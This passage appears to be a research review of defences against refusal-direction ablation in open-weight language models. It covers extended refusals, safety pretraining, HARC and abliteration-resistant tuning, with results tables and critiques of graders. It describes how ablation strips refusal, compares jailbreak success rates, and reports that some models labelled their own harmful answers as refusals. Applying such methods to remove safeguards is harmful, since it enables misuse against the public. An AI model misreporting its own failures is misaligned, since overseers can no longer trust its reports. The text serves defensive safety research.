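Training the four smaller models on about 50,000 written safe answers worked less well than SafeReAct. It left 7 to 27 percent of answers harmful and lowered the models' mathematics scores by 13 to 25 points. SafeReAct also worked on a medical model, where harmful answers fell from 66 to 6 percent and the score on a medical exam fell from 77 to 74.

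These figures measure harm, so a vague or useless answer counts as a success, just as a refusal does. Li and colleagues looked for refusals only when they checked for over-refusal. On XSTest's harmless questions, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase rose from 2–3 percent to 3–4 percent. The increase is small, but a phrase list misses some refusals. The results table also lists one model twice, so it is unclear which figures belong to which model.

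### How far the result carries over to ablation

Calling the safety "hidden" assumes that the models once had it. OpenThinker did, because its developers started from a safety-trained Qwen model. Li and colleagues note that the R1-distilled models did not start from safety-trained models. Any caution they already had presumably came from general text, or from the stronger model whose reasoning they learned to imitate. Yu and colleagues found refusal circuits in base models, which makes this plausible.

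Ablation also damages refusal in a different way from further training. Further training can leave a refusal signal in place and strengthen something that competes with it, so weakening the competitor can restore refusal. Ablation deletes the component along r, which changing a competing ability cannot restore. If an ablated model began to refuse again without new training, the refusal would have to depend on other directions. The same experiment on ablated models would therefore be a good test of the several-directions view.

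The closest evidence comes from Arditi and colleagues' ablated models, where a safety prompt sharply lowered attack success in Llama-2 but had little effect in Qwen. Even in Llama-2, the drop may reflect instruction-following rather than surviving safety behaviour.

SafeReAct gives no evidence that larger models keep more hidden safety. It reduced harmful answers to between 0 and 3 percent at every size from 7B to 32B, so a trend with size would be hard to detect.

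### Refusals that explain themselves

Other researchers have tried to build refusals that survive ablation. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated signal that is easy to remove. Labunets makes a similar argument about refusals that open with the same words.

Their remedy was a longer refusal made up of a neutral description of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. Asked about phishing, for example, the model explains what email spoofing is and then declines to give techniques. GPT-4o wrote such answers to 4,289 harmful prompts. The team mixed these with 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and trained three models on the mix. The table compares those models with the originals on 550 harmful questions and on MMLU, a test of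 general knowledge.

| Model | Refusal before ablation | Refusal after | Coherent answers after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended refusal | 100% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, extended refusal | 100% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0 | 64.5 |
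| Llama-2 7B, original | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama-2 7B, extended refusal | 100% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4 | 41.8 |

The gap after ablation is at least 72 points in every model. The training lowered MMLU scores by about one point. Ablation then lowered the scores of two of the three retrained models by roughly another five points, so anyone who ablates those two gets a less capable and less compliant model. The team did not test whether the retrained models refuse more harmless requests.

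It is less certain that the surviving behaviour is refusal. The "refusal score" is the share of answers that a language model rated safe, and these could include incoherent answers. In Llama-2, 10.9 percent of answers after ablation were incoherent. Even if all of those were rated safe, about 82 percent of answers were both coherent and rated safe, so incoherence explains little of the result.

A neutral description with no refusal after it would also pass. The models learned in training to begin with that description, so an ablated model could give it and stop. That would still be safe, but it would be a partial answer rather than a refusal. Sorting the answers by hand would show how many were of each kind.

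Llama Guard, the second grader, put the three scores at 89.3, 94.6 and 90.4 percent. Abu Shairah and colleagues say the two graders differ by at most four points, but at 1.5B they differ by 7.4.

The comparison also does not control for the amount of safety training. The retrained models saw thousands of harmful prompts that the originals did not, so some of the gain may come from this extra training rather than from longer refusals. Training another copy on the same prompts with short refusals would separate the two effects.

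Abu Shairah and colleagues explain the protection by the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Ablation shrank that distance by 38 percent in the original Qwen 1.5B, but by only 13 percent in the retrained one. Llama-2 doesn't fit this explanation. After ablation, the distance was still larger in the original Llama-2 (83.3) than in the retrained one (61.0), yet the original refused 20.7 percent of the questions and the retrained model refused 92.7 percent. A model can evidently represent harmful and harmless prompts very differently and still answer both, as the recognition view holds.

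Refusal may instead have survived because of timing. The retrained models begin their answers with a description, so they may not yet be preparing to refuse at the end of the prompt, where the team measured the direction it ablated. Winninger raised the same possibility for reasoning models. If the edit missed refusal for this reason, the experiment would provide little evidence about whether refusal had spread over more directions.

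The three models show no steady effect of size. The smallest kept the most refusal, and the largest comes from a different family.

### Safety in the original training text

Developers can also introduce safety earlier, in the general text a model learns from. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, using versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, that another team had released. Each version had been trained on a different mixture of data. Agnihotri's team gave every version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after ablation.

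| Training data | Effect of ablation on refusal of harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Refusal fell |
| Safe text only | Refusal fell |
| Safe text, plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones | Most refusals before ablation, many of them lost |
| The same, plus tags that mark harmful content | Small loss |
| The same rewritten text, plus refusal dialogues | Reduced loss |
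| Rewritten text, tags and refusal dialogues | Smallest loss |

The version with rewritten text alone refused more harmful prompts than any other version before ablation, but it lost much of that refusal afterwards. A high refusal rate in an unablated model is therefore a poor guide to how much refusal will survive.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is easy to neutralise, but they did not test a version trained that way. Every version trained on refusal dialogues was also trained on filtered and rewritten text, and those versions held up fairly well. The evidence supports combining methods, but it does not show that refusal training is the weakest of them. Each version was tested on only 50 harmful prompts, so a refusal rate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and the ranking of versions with similar rates is uncertain.

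All the versions are the same size, so they cannot show an effect of scale. Among the study's comparison models, Llama-3.3 (70 billion parameters) lost more refusal than GLM-4 (nine billion), whereas the several-directions view predicts that larger models lose less. Qwen3-14B lost none. It had also lost little in Hadetskyi's and Winninger's studies, which strengthens the suspicion that this model is an exception.

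The grading was stricter about wording than in the extended-refusal study. Any attempt to fulfil a request, even a partial one, counted as a non-refusal, so a warning followed by help should not have passed as refusal. To choose an automatic grader, the team compared each candidate with labels from two people, who had agreed on 195 of 200 answers.

| Grader | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
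| ChatGPT-5 | about 0.98 |
| GLM-4 | about 0.79 |
| Word list | about 0.75 |
| GPT-oss | negative |

Most of the failures were familiar, such as answers that open with a caution and then give substantial help. The figure for ChatGPT-5 may overstate how well it grades, because the correlations compare totals for each model rather than individual answers. A grader that wrongly labelled one answer a refusal and missed one real refusal would still get that model's total right. The 200 answers also came from only ten prompts.

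The researchers also asked the models to judge their own answers. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all their answers to harmful prompts as refusals, including ones that ChatGPT-5 judged to be attempts to help. Developers therefore cannot rely on these models to report when their own refusal has failed.

Ablation did not make the models refuse many harmless prompts, but the team did not measure the quality of their answers. It also recorded only refusals, though these versions would be a good test of the writing-habit view because they differ in how much cautionary text they learned from. If warnings are a habit of writing, the versions trained on cautionary passages should produce more warnings, even after ablation.

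### Tying the harm signal to refusal

If ablated models still recognise harm but no longer act on it, developers could try to make the two signals harder to separate. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, designed a training method for this purpose, although they wanted to stop jailbreaks and not ablation. For a harmful request, the method applies the penalty

max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − f)

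Here h is the cosine similarity between the model's activation and the harmfulness direction, and f is the same measure for the refusal direction. If a harmful request gives h = 0.6 and f = 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, and the model can lower it only by raising f. Harmless requests add a penalty when either h or f is positive.

The method applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Chua's team had found that a model can register harm while writing an answer even if it did not register harm in the request. Further terms train the model on written refusals and keep its behaviour on harmless requests close to the original.

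The team tested models of two sizes from each of two families. In the table, the jailbreak score is an average across four kinds of jailbreak, and XSTest and CoCoNot measure refusal of harmless requests. Each cell gives the figures before and after training.

| Model | Jailbreak score | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.2 → 13.3 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 71.4 → 71.7 |
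| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.3 → 14.8 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% | 79.8 → 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 43.0 → 9.2 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% | 66.8 → 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 61.8 → 6.4 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 79.3 → 79.5 |

Jailbreaks became much less effective at both model sizes, with little loss of ability. Over-refusal rose more in the large models. On CoCoNot it rose more than fivefold in Qwen2.5 72B, although Chua and colleagues describe over-refusal in the large models as close to the original level.

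The paper calls the jailbreak score an attack success rate, but according to its appendix, the score is an average rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0 to 1 (shown here out of 100). An answer gets a 2 for a warning or general information and a 3 for related content without disclaimers. Wording alone can therefore change a rating in the middle of the scale, although complete harmful instructions should still get the top rating.

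It is unknown whether HARC protects against ablation. It was designed to resist attackers who can only send prompts, and a small amount of further training on harmful examples undid it. HARC could even make ablation more damaging, because its training made the harmfulness and refusal directions more alike in the layers it targeted. Ablating the refusal direction would therefore remove more of the harmfulness direction too. At a cosine of 0.8 between the two, only 60 percent of the harmfulness direction's length would remain. An ablated HARC model might then detect harm less well than an ordinary ablated model, much as Reblitz-Richardson's ablated Llama-3.1 lost some of its moral judgement.

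### Training against ablation itself

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that protected open models remained vulnerable to simple attacks.

They also examined the activations of a small ablated model, Llama-3.2 1B, which few studies have done. Before the model began to answer, its activations clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones. As it wrote, the activations for the harmful requests it answered moved towards those for harmless requests. The model refused every harmful request whose activations stayed separate, but it also refused some whose activations moved. This differs from Chua's finding that unablated models often register harm while answering a jailbreak. The ablation or the model's size may explain the difference. The method may also explain it, because a two-dimensional plot can miss a signal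 in other dimensions.

Kuo and colleagues then proposed a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Each training step ablates a copy of the model, measures how readily that copy produces harmful text, and adjusts the original to make such text less likely. They tested ART alone and on top of SEAM and TAR, two earlier defences against harmful retraining. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after ablation.

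| Model and existing defence | Without ART | With ART |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, none | 93% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 1B, SEAM | 80% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 1B, TAR | 76% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, none | 99% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, SEAM | 98% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, TAR | 83% | 67% |

ART helped in every case, but about half or more of the requests still succeeded. These success rates are the worst case over many different edits, so they are not comparable with the results for extended refusals, which Abu Shairah's team measured one edit at a time. Testing both defences the same way would show whether extended refusals are really the stronger protection.

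The effect on ordinary use was mixed. Gemma refused none of the harmless requests before ART and 11 percent afterwards. With SEAM the rate rose from 3 to 9 percent, and with TAR it fell from 13.5 to 5 percent. The quality of Gemma's answers to ordinary instructions changed little.

ART penalises harmful text from the ablated copy but doesn't reward it for refusing. The grader judged only whether an answer was harmful, so the failed requests may have produced refusals, vague answers or nonsense. ART alone lowered the success rate by 44 points at 1B and 34 points at 8B, but the two models come from different families, so the difference cannot be attributed to size.

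Kuo and colleagues conclude that durable protection for open models would have to remove the harmful knowledge itself, because a defence that only suppresses answers leaves that knowledge in the model, where someone could recover it.
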